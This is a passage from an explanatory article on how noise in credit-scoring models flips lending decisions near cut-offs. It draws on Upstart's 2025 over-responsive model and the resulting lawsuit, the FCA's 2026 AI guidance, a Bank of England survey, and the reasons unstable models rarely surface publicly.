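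Noise in a lender's estimates matters a great deal near a cut-off. Suppose two applicants each have a true default probability of 15 per cent, and the lender's cut-off is 20 per cent. The lender's estimate of the log-odds has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the applicant with a long credit history and 0.4 for the one with a thin file.

| True default probability | Correct decision | Chance of the wrong decision, error of 0.2 | Chance of the wrong decision, error of 0.4 |
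|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Approve | 4% | 19% |
| 25% | Decline | 7.5% | 24% |

Doubling the error makes a wrongful refusal nearly five times as likely. It also makes it likelier that a risky applicant with a thin file gets a loan, which is good for her only if she can repay it. (These errors are much larger than the differences Blattner and Nelson measured.)

Their study doesn't measure decision flips, and a score that predicts badly can still be stable. But there are reasons to think that decisions about the same people also flip more often. A card purchase of 100 raises utilisation by one percentage point for someone with total limits of 10,000, and by 20 points for someone whose only card has a limit of 500. In the worked example's model, the first adds 0.03 to the log-odds and the second adds 0.6. A test that moves everyone's utilisation by one point would not capture this difference.

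A lender can check this by reporting its flip rate separately for thin and long credit files. If Blattner and Nelson are right about the source of the noise, collecting more data on people with thin files, such as rent payments, should help more than refitting the model.

### Upstart's cautious quarter

Upstart runs a US lending platform whose models assess borrowers for banks, credit unions and investors. In the third quarter of 2025, its models reduced approvals without any change in the applicants' own files. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), executives explained the disappointing result to investors that November by saying that the models had detected signs of economic stress during the summer, and had therefore reduced approvals and raised interest rates. The conversion rate, roughly the share of applications that end in a loan, fell from 23.9 to 20.6 per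 cent.

Upstart made 428,056 loans in the quarter, according to its results announcement (Upstart, 2025). At the earlier conversion rate it would have made about 69,000 more. Flipped decisions explain only part of that gap. Some applicants turned down an offer because the rate was higher, and the company's marketing had also reached people who were less likely to convert. But Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said the change came mainly from approvals. The strongest borrowers mostly saw slightly higher rates, while refusals rose among the riskier ones. Conversion was still well above the 16.3 per cent of a year earlier.

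A lender should take account of a worsening economy, so some of these changed decisions may have been justified. But Gu said that part of the movement was noise. Upstart estimates current conditions from recent repayments, which are only a sample. He called the system "a little overly responsive to the latest changes".

Suppose a model adjusts its estimates for a group of borrowers by looking at the latest 2,000 repayment records, of which 5 per cent are defaults. The standard error of that default rate is

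√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) = 0.0049

or about half a percentage point. A chance rise from 5 to 5.5 per cent adds 0.10 to the log-odds of everyone in the group. The applicant in the worked example who gets her loan at a utilisation of 0.43 has a margin of only 0.024, so she would lose it, along with everyone else in the group whose margin is below 0.10. To halve the standard error with data alone, the lender would need four times as many records. Gu said that Upstart had found techniques that cut its measurement error by about half, and that he expected unwanted monthly swings in conversion to fall by a similar amount. In November 2025 this was still a forecast.

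The executives' accounts don't fit together very well. According to the results announcement, the platform is "performing exactly as designed". On the call, Dave Girouard, the chief executive, described the model's caution as "a feature, not a bug", but also said the model was "maybe overreacting". American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes a Jefferies analyst who found the explanation confusing and at odds with the rest of the market. Both of Girouard's descriptions could be true, since a model can work as intended and still respond too strongly.

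A shareholder sued the lending platform Upstart in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes the claim that the company had calibrated its latest model, Model 22, too conservatively, which reduced approvals and therefore revenue. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) reports that the suit was filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The allegations concern what Upstart told investors about its model, and refused applicants are not involved in the case.

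The Upstart episode is evidence that a sensitive model can change the outcome for tens of thousands of applications in three months. It doesn't show how the model responds to a typing error in one person's income. The conversion rate couldn't show that anyway, because it records only the net change. If typing errors turned 10,000 approvals into refusals and 10,000 refusals into approvals, the rate would stay the same.

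### What supervisors find

Supervisors can look inside firms, so they could in principle report how often decisions flip. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) came closest to having an opportunity to do this on 19 October 2026, when it published *AI in financial services* (2026). The report gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from contacts with industry, supervisory work and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support.

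In June, the FCA promised examples on model testing and explainability, as well as governance and fairness to customers, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026). But the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), identifies the guidance's three main subjects as the duty to consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Operational resilience mostly means keeping services running when something breaks, so a lender could achieve it with a model that refuses people because of rounding.

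Lawyers disagree about how much the publication tells firms. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare their uses of AI with the examples and to expect closer scrutiny. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks the publication reveals little about what the regulator expects. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 firms. That number can't be read as a count of unstable models, because failings in the use of AI could include anything from weak record-keeping to poor oversight.

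Examples also can't show how often something happens. If the FCA praises a bank for testing how its credit model responds to wrong inputs, readers learn that one bank runs the test, but not how many others do or what share of decisions changed. The headline of O’Hanlon (2026), *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, may be the most relevant warning for lenders. The Equifax error reached many lenders at once because they all bought scores from the same company.

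The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of 118 firms in November 2024. Three-quarters already used AI. Only 34 per cent said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46 per cent said they understood it partly, often because another company had built it. About 55 per cent of uses involved some automated decision-making, though only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Among firms using AI, 81 per cent used some method to explain their models, and SHAP was one of the two most popular. The headline results don't include flip rates or any measure of whether explanations stay the same when an input changes slightly.

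The finding about partial understanding makes robustness tests more important, but it doesn't show that banks run them. The answers are also self-reported and two years old, and they cover the whole financial sector, so they provide little evidence about credit models in particular.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Few lenders publish robustness tests, and none of the records above includes a flip rate for a named lender's model. The small number of known failures therefore does not show that the models are stable.

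Suppose 30 per cent of lenders have a seriously unstable model, and in a given year 95 per cent of them have no publicly reported failure, compared with 99 per cent of other lenders. A lender with no reported failure then has a 29 per cent chance of having an unstable model, about one percentage point below the initial estimate. The absence of reported failures would be stronger evidence if unstable models were usually discovered, but there are good reasons to think they aren't.

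An applicant sees the decision on only one version of her application, so she can't know that a balance 20 lower would have got her the loan unless the lender tells her. The lender doesn't normally run the model with the lower balance either. A default that follows a mistaken approval looks like any other default, and the lender never learns that an applicant it refused by mistake would have repaid.

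The failures that became public had unusual features. Equifax's error had one cause, a start date and an end date, and it affected hundreds of thousands of people. Upstart's executives had to explain why fee revenue was about 6 per cent lower than they had expected. The FTC ran its study because Congress had ordered it. Isolated flips across a loan book have no single cause, don't reduce revenue much and wouldn't prompt anyone to investigate. Public records therefore contain more information about large errors shared by many people than about small ones.

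Lenders also have little to gain from openness. Regulators and claimants could use a published flip rate against a lender, while competitors that ran no tests would have nothing to disclose. Upstart was unusually frank about its model's noise, and the shareholder now alleges in the suit that the model overreacted.

Still, a lender's silence doesn't prove there is a problem, because a lender with a simple scorecard and a good testing programme might say just as little. Most applicants are also probably too far from the cut-off for a small error to change the decision.

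The lenders that bought Equifax's scores in March 2022 could have counted exactly how many of their decisions the errors changed, because they knew their own cut-offs and could obtain both the wrong and the corrected score for each affected applicant. In August 2022, Equifax said it was working with its customers to determine the actual impact on consumers. US rules generally require lenders to keep loan applications for only 25 months, so many of the records may be gone by now.
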